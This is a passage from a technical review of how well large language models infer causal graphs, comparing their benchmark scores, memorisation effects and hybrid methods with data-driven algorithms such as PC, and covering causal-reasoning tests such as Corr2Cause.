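GPT-4 still did fairly well on the two small medical graphs. On the Covid-19 respiratory graph, it proposed ten edges, nine of them correct, and missed eleven others. Its normalised SHD was 0.60 on that graph and 0.74 on the Alzheimer's graph, not far from GPT-4o's 0.80 on the less familiar small graphs in CausalGraphBench. These two independent comparisons suggest that the models can identify some causal relations in small graphs they have not seen, well enough to beat an empty graph but far from the near-perfect scores on Cancer and Asia.

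The Swedish transport score is harder to interpret. GPT-4 claimed about 16 edges and found four of the ten known edges. Some of the other twelve or so may also be correct, because the experts' two lists cover only 20 of the 110 possible edges.

A graph published after a model's training can still describe familiar facts. By 2021 there was already a large literature on how Covid-19 damages the lungs, so GPT-4 had plenty of relevant material to draw on for that graph. Using new graphs prevents a model from recalling the published answer, but it does not separate reasoning from knowledge, and Srivastava and colleagues accept this. They are concerned with how useful a model would be to a scientist, who would also be working with a mixture of known and new variables.

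They also ran M1 to M3 on the new graphs, and most scores were at or near zero. In M2, GPT-4 scored 0 on the Alzheimer's graph however many edges it was given, although it found 9 of the 19 when prompted breadth-first. It must have treated the M2 prompt differently, perhaps by declining to complete a dataset it did not recognise. If so, the contrast between 0 here and 1 on Asia shows that GPT-4 recognised Asia, but is little evidence of how many of Asia's edges it could have worked out for itself.

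M3 has the opposite problem, because a model given half the graph can score high on the remaining variables without having memorised them. GPT-4 scored 0.91 on the Covid-19 respiratory graph and 0.67 on the Alzheimer's graph, neither of which it could have memorised. A high M3 score for variables, such as the 0.92 on Insurance, therefore does not prove recall.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, whose training ended after the new graphs appeared. GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4 on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on the Covid-19 respiratory graph, so having a paper or two in the training text evidently made little difference. Asia and Cancer are different because many tutorials, papers and software manuals repeat them. The researchers recommend collecting new graphs every year. Models trained since 2025 may have seen all four graphs from this study.

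They also recommend combining models with data. They used GPT-4's breadth-first graph to guide the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables and then removes links that statistical tests do not support. In the combined version, PC cannot remove a link that GPT-4 proposed, and GPT-4's arrows are fixed before PC orients the rest. On artificial data generated from the Alzheimer's graph, PC alone had an F1 of 0.51 with one statistical test and 0.27 with another. The combined version had 0.66 and 0.73 (the introduction gives 0.67). The gain came from finding more links, but the combined version also added false ones. It made 15 errors with the first test and 12 with the second, against 14 for GPT-4 alone.

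GPT-4's contribution was hard to improve by simple filtering. Deleting the half of the combined graph's edges with the weakest statistical support lowered F1 on the Alzheimer's graph to 0.50. Telling the algorithm which edges experts had ruled out raised F1 on the transport graph from 0.67 to 0.70, but ruling out random pairs that GPT-4 had not linked made the results worse.

Recall could still affect individual scores on larger networks. Kitson and Constantinou disguised the variable names, but most researchers use the published names or close versions of them, and one prompt in CausalBN-Bench also gave the network's name. The most suspicious result is Gemini 2.5 Pro's unusually low error on Alarm. Alarm is the one larger network whose variables GPT-4 and GPT-4o could list almost completely, so a newer model might have memorized more of its edges. None of the probes described here included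 Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asking it to list Alarm's edges given only the network's name would be a simple first check.

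## How do models compare with algorithms that learn from data?

A structure-learning algorithm uses only data, so it cannot recall a published graph. Its scores on the benchmark networks show how much of a network's structure can be learned from data without knowledge of the subject. Several recent methods combine this evidence with a language model's suggestions.

### How PC and hill climbing find a graph

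PC, a constraint-based algorithm that Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, links every pair of variables and then uses statistical tests to remove links. On the Cancer network, it starts with ten links. It deletes the link between pollution and smoking because the two are unrelated. It then compares only records that agree on a third variable. Smoking and the X-ray result are unrelated among patients with the same cancer status, so PC deletes that link, along with four others. Four links remain, and PC can orient them all from the collider at cancer. If a small sample makes two linked variables look unrelated in a test, PC deletes a true edge and never restores it.

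Hill climbing, a score-based algorithm, usually starts with no edges. At each step it tries every addition, deletion or reversal of a single edge, makes the change that most improves a score, and stops when no change helps. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the log-likelihood of the records minus (k/2) ln N, where k is the number of probabilities the graph needs and N is the number of records. For example, adding a false edge from smoking to the X-ray result in the Cancer network requires two more probabilities. With 10,000 records, this lowers the score by ln 10,000, or about 9.2 points, while the better fit due to chance raises it by only about 1 point on average, so the algorithm rejects the edge. Hill climbing can still get stuck on a wrong graph that no single change improves. It also cannot choose between graphs that fit all observations equally well,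 because they have the same score.

Language models and the algorithms each have an advantage in this comparison. A language model can use the meanings of the variable names, for example to infer that a trip to Asia came before the illness, but it has no data from the particular network. The algorithms can't use those meanings, but they learn from artificial records with no missing values, measurement errors or hidden causes. Kitson and Constantinou acknowledge that this probably makes the algorithms look better than they would in practice.

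### GPT-4-Turbo against eight algorithms

Zhou and colleagues compared eight algorithms with their best language-model setting, in which GPT-4-Turbo received the variable names, encyclopedia text and 500 records. The table gives the SHD of the model and four of the algorithms. The last column, which is not from their comparison, gives the score of a graph with no edges.

| Network | GPT-4-Turbo | PC | Hill climbing | MIGA | LiNGAM | No edges |
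|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Earthquake | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Survey | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Sachs | 54 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 34 | 17 |
| Child | 42 | 29 | 20 | 11 | 72 | 25 |
| Insurance | 152 | 45 | 48 | 21 | 175 | 52 |
| Water | 70 | 68 | 56 | 47 | 142 | 66 |
| Mildew | 103 | 34 | 59 | 29 | 162 | 46 |
| Alarm | 88 | 36 | 49 | 12 | 130 | 46 |
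| Barley | 174 | 77 | 95 | 65 | 225 | 84 |
| Hailfinder | 1,225 | 56 | 59 | 38 | 340 | 66 |
| Hepar II | 1,286 | 117 | 101 | 79 | 445 | 123 |
| Win95pts | 909 | 119 | 153 | 56 | 520 | 112 |

GPT-4-Turbo beat the empty graph only on Earthquake. It was comparable with the classical algorithms on Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, but on Sachs it made 54 errors and PC made 10. Zhou and colleagues count Sachs as a small network, so their conclusion that the model is comparable with the classical algorithms on small networks does not hold for all of them. On the three networks with more than 50 variables, GPT-4-Turbo made 8 to 22 times as many errors as PC.

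Many of the algorithms also lose to the empty graph. Only two beat it on all 14 networks: MIGA, a genetic algorithm, and MMHC, which uses statistical tests to narrow the candidate links before hill climbing. PC ties with the empty graph on Asia and loses to it on Child, Water and Win95pts. Hill climbing loses on six networks. DAG-GNN, which uses a neural network, beats the empty graph on only three, and LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects, loses on all 14. That assumption suits continuous measurements better than the categories in these networks. GPT-4-Turbo has a lower SHD than LiNGAM on nine networks, but this is weak evidence that the model performs well.

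The comparison also reflects the weakness of asking models about one pair of variables at a time. Kitson and Constantinou instead asked three small models from 2025 for whole graphs, and the merged answers beat the empty graph on seven of the ten networks that the two studies share.

### Ways of combining a model with data

The most direct way to combine the two is to use the model's answers as a prior, a belief held before seeing the data. Researchers can fix the model's edges in advance, as Srivastava and colleagues did with their PC hybrid on the Alzheimer's graph, or raise a graph's score for each edge that agrees with the model.

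A more cautious method lets the data decide which variables have a link and uses the model only for direction. Li and Russo use the directions on which all of the model's answers agree, but only where the statistical tests have left the link in place. The model can therefore orient an edge but cannot add one. On standard networks with 5,000 records, Gemini 2.5 Flash's directions reduced the average SHD of a variant of PC from 3.4 to 0.7 on Cancer, from 6.0 to 2.8 on Asia and from 9.2 to 5.1 on Child. (SHD is safer than F1 here. On Cancer, the same PC variant has an average recall of 0.15 and an F1 of 0.94, which is possible only if the F1 leaves out runs that found no edges.)

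On the Cancer network, a graph built breadth-first from the language model alone had every true edge and four extra ones, for an SHD of 4. This is the same score as a model that affirmed every indirect effect as well as every direct one. Data help with this kind of error, because a test can show that smoking and the X-ray result are unrelated once cancer is known.

Peng and colleagues' CauScientist method starts from either the language model's graph or an algorithm's, whichever has the better BIC, and accepts the model's edits only if they improve that score. On Alarm, combining Qwen3-32B with AVICI, a neural algorithm, gave an SHD of 17.8, against 61.8 for Qwen3-32B alone and 46 for an empty graph. The most striking result, a reduction in the SHD of an algorithm called FCI from 16 to 1.2 on Cancer, is less impressive than it looks because FCI's starting scores, an SHD of 16 and an F1 of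 0.33, are exactly those of answering "yes" to all 20 questions. The data also included experiments on every variable, which provide information about causal direction that ordinary observations lack.

Other methods build two graphs and then settle the conflicts between them. Batool and colleagues have GPT-4o write a schema for each dataset that sorts the variables into likely causes, intermediates and outcomes and rules out some directions. For example, a patient's age may affect a clinical measurement, but not the reverse. GPT-4o then judges each ordered pair ten times and checks the majority answer against the schema. This produces one graph, and GES, a score-based algorithm, produces the other. The method keeps edges that both graphs contain and scores the rest on a weighted mix of fit to the data (40%), a test for nonlinear dependence (25%) and the model's confidence (35%).

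On the five small networks, the combined method had an average F1 of 0.84, against 0.56 for GES and 0.57 for GPT-4o with descriptions. It had the highest F1 of any method tested on every network except Gait, where GES alone scored 0.79 and the combined method scored 0.68. Much of the gain on the Alzheimer's network came from the schema, since the combined method's F1 there fell from 0.88 to 0.57 without it.

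### Averaging the two graphs

In August 2026, Kitson and Constantinou published the widest test of a hybrid method, on 26 networks. They give each pair of variables four probabilities: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, a link of unknown direction, and no link. They get one set of probabilities by averaging the language models' 18 answers for each network. They get another from the data by running three algorithms (PC, FGES and Tabu), each on 15 samples of 10,000 records, and averaging the resulting graphs. They then average the two sets of probabilities with equal weight.

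Suppose the algorithms are certain that smoking and bronchitis are linked but cannot tell which causes which, while the models give a probability of 0.9 to smoking causing bronchitis and 0.1 to no link. Averaging the two gives 0.5 to a link of unknown direction, 0.45 to smoking causing bronchitis and 0.05 to no link. A program keeps every pair whose probability of a link is at least 0.3 and adds the edges in order of probability, skipping any that would close a loop. Here it keeps the link and takes the direction from the models. An edge found only by the algorithms or only by the models passes the threshold if they give it a probability of at least 0.6.

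The table shows the results for the ten classic networks in the study and the averages for all 26.

| Network | F1, data | F1, models | F1, combined | SHD, data | SHD, models | SHD, combined | SHD, no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Sachs | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 17 |
| Child | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 25 |
| Insurance | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 22 | 31 | 15 | 52 |
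| Water | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 54 | 73 | 70 | 66 |
| Mildew | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 32 | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Alarm | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 12 | 33 | 11 | 46 |
| Barley | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 59 | 87 | 50 | 84 |
| Hailfinder | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 40 | 72 | 32 | 66 |
| Hepar II | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 48 | 115 | 55 | 123 |
| All 26 networks | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 24.7 | 43.4 | 22.3 | 49.4 |

The combined graph had a higher F1 than both of its sources on 22 of the 26 networks. The average gain was 0.099 over the data alone, 0.188 over the models alone, and 0.056 over the better of the two on each network. The data-only graph was a strong baseline because merging the three algorithms had raised its F1 by 0.062 over the average single run. SHD improved less. It was lower than the better source's on 15 networks in the paper's detailed results, though the text gives 16.

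The algorithms found 80% of the true edges and the models found 60%, but the models gave the right direction for 96% of the true edges they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms. Combining the two corrected 210 of the 312 true edges whose direction the algorithms got wrong or only weakly supported.

Sachs is an extreme case because observational data cannot orient any of its 17 edges. Whenever two molecules in the graph share an effect, they are also directly connected, so there is no collider that tests could detect. Any directions in the data-only graph are therefore arbitrary, and the program breaks ties alphabetically. The models found few of the edges, but their directions helped to raise F1 from 0.61 to 0.73.

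Nearly all of the average gain comes from directions that observations cannot determine. When Kitson and Constantinou ignored these directions, the average SHD was 26.2 for the combined graphs and 26.6 for graphs learned from the data alone.

The method can also make results worse, as on Water, where adding the models' answers raised the SHD from 54 to 70, worse than an empty graph. Using a different weight for each network would have raised the average F1 from 0.76 to 0.79, but choosing those weights required knowing the true graphs, and early attempts to choose them without that knowledge failed. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 records helped more, raising the combined F1 from 0.67 to 0.76.

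### Did the models recognise the disguised networks?

After reviewers raised the possibility that models were recalling the networks, Kitson and Constantinou asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate from 0 to 10 how easily someone could identify each network from prompts with the disguised names and from prompts with the original ones.

The new names disguised some networks but not the most famous ones. With names alone, Mildew's rating fell from 7 to 2 and that of the accidents-at-sea network from 6 to 2, but Child, Hailfinder and Sachs stayed at 9, and Alarm fell only from 10 to 9. The average fell from 6.2 to 5.1. Claude identified Alarm partly from its count of 37 variables, and for the well-known networks it could match the new names to the old ones.

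Networks that were easier to identify did not gain significantly more from the combination. The correlation between the rating and the gain in F1 was 0.14 with names alone and 0.18 with descriptions. Recall of the networks would affect the models' own scores more directly. The 11 networks rated 7 or higher with names alone have an average model-only F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the other 15. This gives no sign that recall raised the average, but it does not rule out recall, because the recognisable networks are larger, which lowers their scores.

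The ratings are one model's judgments, and the audit did not repeat the experiment with the original names, so it is unclear whether the disguise changed any score. The models' 96% accuracy on direction could also be partly due to hints in the new names and descriptions.

### Should a model decide edges at all?

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) makes the strongest case against these methods, arguing that a model should never determine whether an edge exists or which way it points, even indirectly through a prior. Three of its four researchers also worked on CausalBN-Bench.

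Their theoretical argument is not convincing. They contrast language models, which predict each word from all the words before it, with causal graphs, in which each variable depends only on its direct causes. Suppose rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once the ground is known to be wet, rain adds nothing to the prediction of how people walk, yet a language model still has the word "rain" in its input. But the model can learn that the word makes no difference, and the order in which it processes text does not determine what it has learned about the world.

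Their objection to priors is stronger. Under Bayes' rule, a researcher can add the logarithm of a prior probability to the log-likelihood of the data, so an edge that is 90% likely would raise the score by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. But a model's stated confidence is not a measured probability. The log-likelihood term also grows with the number of records, while this prior bonus does not. With a large sample, the bonus has little effect unless the researcher inflates it, and an inflated bonus can override good evidence.

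They also tested whether data correct a model's mistakes. GPT-4 supplied priors for 14 bnlearn networks, using either background text that the researchers had checked and edited or unedited text from sites such as Wikipedia. The scoring method rejected few of the wrong edges in either case, and most of those from the unedited text remained. The edited text led to fewer errors only because GPT-4 proposed fewer wrong edges when using it. Similarly, in Li and Russo's tests, adding the model's constraints lowered F1 by 0.122 on average when the constraints were poor and the statistical evidence was good. Once their program accepts the model's edge directions, it keeps them and discards any test results that conflict with them.

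The paper would still allow a model to guide the search for a graph, for example by suggesting a starting point or changes to try, as long as a score based on data determines the final choice. In its experiments on ten networks with 1,000 records each, narrowing the search with a language model worked better than statistical methods on medium and large networks, though not on small ones. But this narrowing removes pairs that the model rates as unlikely to be causally related. If the search never reconsiders a pair, the model's output in effect rules out an edge, which the paper's own rule forbids.

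The hybrid results suggest a more basic problem with the rule. A score based on observations can never determine whether smoking causes bronchitis or bronchitis causes smoking. That takes an experiment or knowledge of the subject, and direction is what the models in Kitson and Constantinou's study got right most often. Using the model only for directions that the data leave open keeps the statistical evidence intact, though the resulting graph can be no better than the links the algorithm finds.

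The gains may be smaller on unpublished problems. On Li and Russo's random graphs, which a model could not have memorised in full, the model's directions reduced the average SHD from 2.0 to 1.2 with 5 variables, from 6.2 to 5.6 with 10, and from 7.9 to 7.6 with 15.

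## What do the scores say about causal reasoning?

A model may score well on a benchmark network by recalling the graph or using general knowledge. Neither is quite what statisticians mean by causal reasoning, which is working out causes from evidence or predicting what an intervention will do. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways to reach a causal conclusion: empirical knowledge, such as knowing that a hot stove burns, and formal reasoning, which uses rules that hold for any variables. One such rule is that a correlation between A and B does not by itself show that A causes B.

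### Four abilities behind one score

A benchmark score can mix four abilities. The table illustrates them with the Asia network.

| Ability | Example | What a test has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a graph | Listing Asia's eight published edges | The network's name |
| Knowing facts about causes | Tuberculosis can cause an abnormal X-ray | Meaningful variable names |
| Inferring structure from statistical evidence | Tuberculosis and lung cancer are unrelated, but both are related to "either", so both arrows point to "either" | Records, or a list of which variables are independent |
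| Working out the effects of interventions | Preventing bronchitis would not change anyone's risk of lung cancer | A graph and probabilities |

The last example shows why correlations aren't enough to predict the effect of an intervention. In Asia's probability tables, half the patients smoke. Smokers have a 10% chance of lung cancer and a 60% chance of bronchitis, compared with 1% and 30% for non-smokers. Lung cancer is therefore more common among patients with bronchitis (7.0%) than among those without it (4.3%). Smoking produces the whole difference, so a vaccine that eliminated bronchitis would leave the lung cancer rate at 5.5%, even though someone who read the correlation as cause and effect would expect the vaccine to prevent cancer.

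A benchmark that supplies only variable names can test the first two abilities but cannot fully separate them. The evidence on memorisation suggests that recall matters most for the Cancer and Asia networks. The benchmark cannot test the third ability, because the model has no statistics to reason from, and it tests the fourth only weakly. An edge from smoking to cancer implies that changing smoking would change cancer, but the benchmark does not test whether the model can work out by how much, or what to adjust for when estimating the effect.

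Even a name-only test requires some reasoning, because the model has to decide which of the effects it knows about are direct, given the other variables on the list. Recent models often get this wrong.

### The case for knowledge

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman and colleagues, 2023) makes the most favourable case for scores based on variable names. According to *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier paper showed that models can infer causal relations from variable names alone and outperform traditional statistical approaches.

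Their argument that this knowledge is useful does not depend on whether models reason. Every causal analysis needs assumptions about what causes what, and an expert usually has to supply them. A model that drafts a reasonable graph saves the expert time, wherever its knowledge came from. The hybrid methods support this view, because in them the models mainly supplied the directions of edges that observational data do not determine.

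The main objection is that this knowledge is most reliable where people need it least. Du and colleagues point out that the evaluations focused on commonsense causality, and Jin and colleagues add that such knowledge depends on the quality and coverage of the training text. The benchmark results fit this objection, since models do well on burglar alarms and smoking but badly on the protein signals in Sachs, where a biologist might want help. But the objection only limits the claim, because a draft graph of a well-studied subject can still be useful, especially if data are available to check its links.

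### The causal-parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models recite causal statements from their training text.

The argument starts from Pearl's distinction between three levels of question. One of the paper's examples, a published correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates per head, can illustrate all three:

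- Observation: do countries that eat more chocolate have more laureates?
- Intervention: would a country get more laureates if its people ate more chocolate?
- Counterfactual: would Switzerland, which tops both lists, have had fewer laureates if the Swiss had eaten less?

A theorem states that observational data cannot determine the answers to the higher questions in this hierarchy without causal assumptions. The chain and the fork are a simple case because they fit the same records equally well. The theorem seems to imply that a model will never learn about causes, however many observations it is trained on.

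Zečević and colleagues argue that a language model can answer causal questions without inferring causes from data, because text already contains causal facts. A researcher can infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements taken on many mountains or read it in Wikipedia, and a language model does the second. It learns which causal statements tend to go with which questions, and they call this learning "correlations of causal facts". Since text also contains false statements, a model trained on it will be right on some questions and wrong on others. They argue that people use "understanding" to mean learning from measurements, which reading the article does not involve.

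That standard is very strict. Most doctors learned the connection between smoking and lung cancer from textbooks and have never analysed the data, but few people would say these doctors don't understand it. The theorem also applies to any learner, human or machine, and people get round it in the same way, by relying on experiments and reports of them.

The paper acknowledges much of this. It counts a model as causal with respect to a question if the model can give the right causal fact, whatever the source of that fact. The idea that models only recall their right answers from text remains a conjecture. It fits the name-only scores well, but those scores cannot confirm it, because a model that also reasoned would get the same questions right. Testing it requires questions whose answers are not in any text.

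### Questions from recent news

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to write such questions. They distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. At level 1, a model retrieves causal knowledge from its parameters or the prompt. At level 2, it uses knowledge and more sophisticated reasoning to deduce causal relations, including new ones. They hypothesize that language models can do only level 1.

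Part of their argument is theoretical. They point out that a sentence can mention an effect before its cause. But a model trained on many sentences can learn that rain closes schools even if some of them mention the closure first.

The other part is an experiment using CausalProbe 2024, a set of questions the researchers built from texts published after 1 January 2024. They tested four models trained on text that ended between September 2021 and August 2023. All four did clearly worse on the easy and hard versions of CausalProbe 2024 than on older question sets, one of which used text from before 2011. On the hard version, the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, scored below 70%, and LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters got about half right.

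Chi and colleagues conclude that the newness of the text is the main cause of the drop, since news stories use everyday language and few technical terms. But the models did worse on the hard version than on the easy one, and both are equally new, so that part of the drop must come from how the questions were written. The hard version deliberately offers misleading causal relations as answers. The older sets also differ from CausalProbe in that their questions come without a background passage.

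Their proposed remedy weakens the conclusion further. It retrieves general knowledge related to the question and reminds the model of its goal. It improved scores most on new and counterfactual questions. If the extra knowledge raised the scores, some of the errors came from missing knowledge rather than missing reasoning.

The study by Chi and colleagues is still a useful warning about the benchmark networks, where scores also fall on less familiar material. It is less informative about graphs because each question concerns one cause and one effect, and it excludes cases with intermediate variables, where models most often make mistakes on networks. The models it tested are also old by now.

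### Corr2Cause, a test without world knowledge

Replacing the variable names with letters is a cleaner way to remove world knowledge. Jin and colleagues did this in Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 computer-generated questions. Each describes the statistical relations among two to six variables and states a causal hypothesis, and the model has to determine whether the hypothesis follows.

In one item built from their templates, the variables A, B and C form a closed system with no hidden causes. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The hypothesis is "A directly causes C".

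The solution follows the steps of the PC algorithm:

1. Start with links between all three pairs.
2. Delete the link between A and B, because they are independent.
3. Ask what C is to A and B. In a chain or a fork with C in the middle, A and B would be correlated. They are not, so C must be a collider, A→C←B.
4. Check the hypothesis. Only this one graph fits the statements, and in it A directly causes C, so the hypothesis is valid.

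If the last statement is instead "A is independent of B given C", there is still no direct link between A and B, but C can no longer be a collider. The graphs A→C→B, A←C←B and A←C→B all fit. C causes A in two of them, so the hypothesis is invalid. Adding "given C" therefore reverses the answer, and a model can't use the meanings of A, B or C to notice this.

Jin and colleagues count a hypothesis as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the statements, so the correct answer is usually "invalid". About 19% of the items in the full set are valid. Of the 90 items with three variables, only 3 are valid, and all three come from the collider.

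### Early and later results

The table gives the scores on the test questions. The 2023 results are from Jin and colleagues, and the 2025 results are from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka, 2025), a Leiden University master's thesis that used a slightly different version of the test set.

| Answers | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "invalid" | – | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
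| Always "valid" | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| BART MNLI, best in 2023 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Jin and colleagues compared their 17 models with random guessing, which they put at an F1 of 0.20, and concluded that the models were close to random. Random guessing was too weak a baseline, because always answering "valid" scores 0.26. GPT-3 Curie gave that answer every time, and GPT-4 scored only 0.03 higher.

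After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-Large, a small model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reached an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 fell to 0.55 when the researchers reworded the hypotheses without changing their meaning, and to 0.68 when they instead reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y. Changing the letters makes no difference to the logic, but it lowered other models' F1 by up to 0.62.

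The program draws arrows only from earlier letters to later ones, which may explain part of this fall. A hypothesis that a later letter directly causes an earlier one is therefore never valid, and Kadziolka found that none of the 194 such items in the test set was valid. A fine-tuned model could learn this rule and ignore the statistics, and the rule would then fail when the alphabet is reversed.

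Reasoning models did much better. Kadziolka gave o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 a single prompt that described the steps of the PC algorithm, with no fine-tuning, and both more than doubled GPT-4's F1. Splitting the task into four prompts, one for each step, raised the scores again. Given the independence statements, both models then found the links without error and had an F1 of 0.99 for identifying colliders, the pattern that CausalBN-Bench reported as the hardest. Most of their remaining mistakes came when they oriented the other edges and judged the hypothesis.

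Kadziolka also compared the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.3 with a version trained further in step-by-step reasoning. On about 100 items where the ordinary model made mistakes in finding the links, the reasoning version made none. It took an average of 66 small steps per item and often returned to the same link several times. The two models share most of what they learned from text, so the reasoning version probably did better because it checked the statements more carefully.

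In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) similarly gave models one step of the PC algorithm at a time and carried each answer over to the next prompt, which improved the scores of five models. The results held up when they renamed the variables or reworded the questions, the two changes on which the fine-tuned models had failed.

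These results count against the strong form of the parrot argument. No text contains the fact that A causes C in a particular puzzle, so a model cannot recite it. The models do recite the algorithm, which textbooks describe and the prompt spelled out, but they also apply it to new cases, as a statistician does when running PC by hand. Applying a known rule to new cases is what Jin and colleagues mean by formal causal reasoning.

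The test gives every independence relation correctly, whereas a researcher with real data has to judge whether a weak correlation is due to chance. Its graphs have at most six variables, and larger graphs are harder here too. In Kadziolka's tests, GPT-4o found exactly the right links for 95% of the items with four variables and 54% of those with six. The questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of them, although a program can easily generate new ones. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and current models probably score higher.

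Corr2Cause scores and name-only scores can differ widely for closely related models. o3-mini did well on Corr2Cause, but o3, a larger model from the same family, barely outscored an empty graph on Child and Alarm. A poor score on a benchmark network is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reason about causes. The model may only lack information about which links the network's author drew.

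### A chain from A to Z

CausalBN-Bench includes a test of 24 questions about causal chains of letters, starting with "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" Each later question adds a letter to the chain, until it runs from A to Z. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and four of the open models scored 100%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have "strong reasoning capabilities in causal learning".

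The expected answer to all 24 questions is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score. This may have inflated the scores of at least two models. OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, which answered "yes" to practically everything in the main causality test, scored 96% and 93% here. LLaMA-33B, which had the highest average F1 of the open models in the main test, came last with 60%.

The results are also hard to check. No whole number of correct answers out of 24 gives 89% or 60%, so either the test included other questions or the figures contain errors. The paper mentions improvements on "both datasets", but it gives only one score per model and no comparison.

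Strictly speaking, "yes" is not always the right answer either. Suppose a lamp can be off, red or green, and a switch changes it from red to green. The switch affects the lamp's state, and the lamp's state affects whether someone can read, because nobody can read when it is off. But the switch makes no difference to reading, since both colours give enough light. Answering "not necessarily" would be reasonable, but it would be scored as wrong.

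A better version would include questions with the answer "no", such as whether C causes A in the same chain, or whether A causes C when B causes both. If half the answers were "no", a constant answer would score 50%, and a high score would show that a model can at least follow the direction of the arrows. The test would still measure only deduction from stated links, which is easier than the task in Corr2Cause, where the model has to find the links first.

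### When names and data disagree

In a name-only benchmark, a model can do well by relying on the usual associations of words. Du and colleagues tested what happens when the data contradict those associations. They created records about a drink and people's health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders (variables that affect both who drinks it and how healthy they are). The drink was beneficial in one dataset and harmful in the other. They presented each dataset under two brand names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar", which had no effect on health.

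GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, the same score as always giving one answer, and none showed any sign of using the data.

This was one illustration with three models from 2024 and early 2025, but it shows that the reliance on names that helps a model orient the edge from smoking to cancer can also make it ignore evidence about an unfamiliar product. The same study tested ten models on 15 kinds of statistical problem. They did much better when they wrote and ran code to analyse the data than when they answered directly from the raw records. When answering directly, all the models had the most trouble with questions about whether a result carries over to another population and about indirect effects,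 which are also a common source of errors on the benchmark networks.

Estimating the size of an effect is even harder. *CauSciBench*, a benchmark presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested seven frontier models on more than 300 questions from scientific papers, textbooks and artificial data. The models had to choose a method and variables, compute the effect and interpret the result. They did worse on real data than on the other material, and they struggled most with choosing a suitable method. They often fell back on methods that measure correlation, which is like expecting a bronchitis vaccine to prevent lung cancer because the two diseases are correlated.
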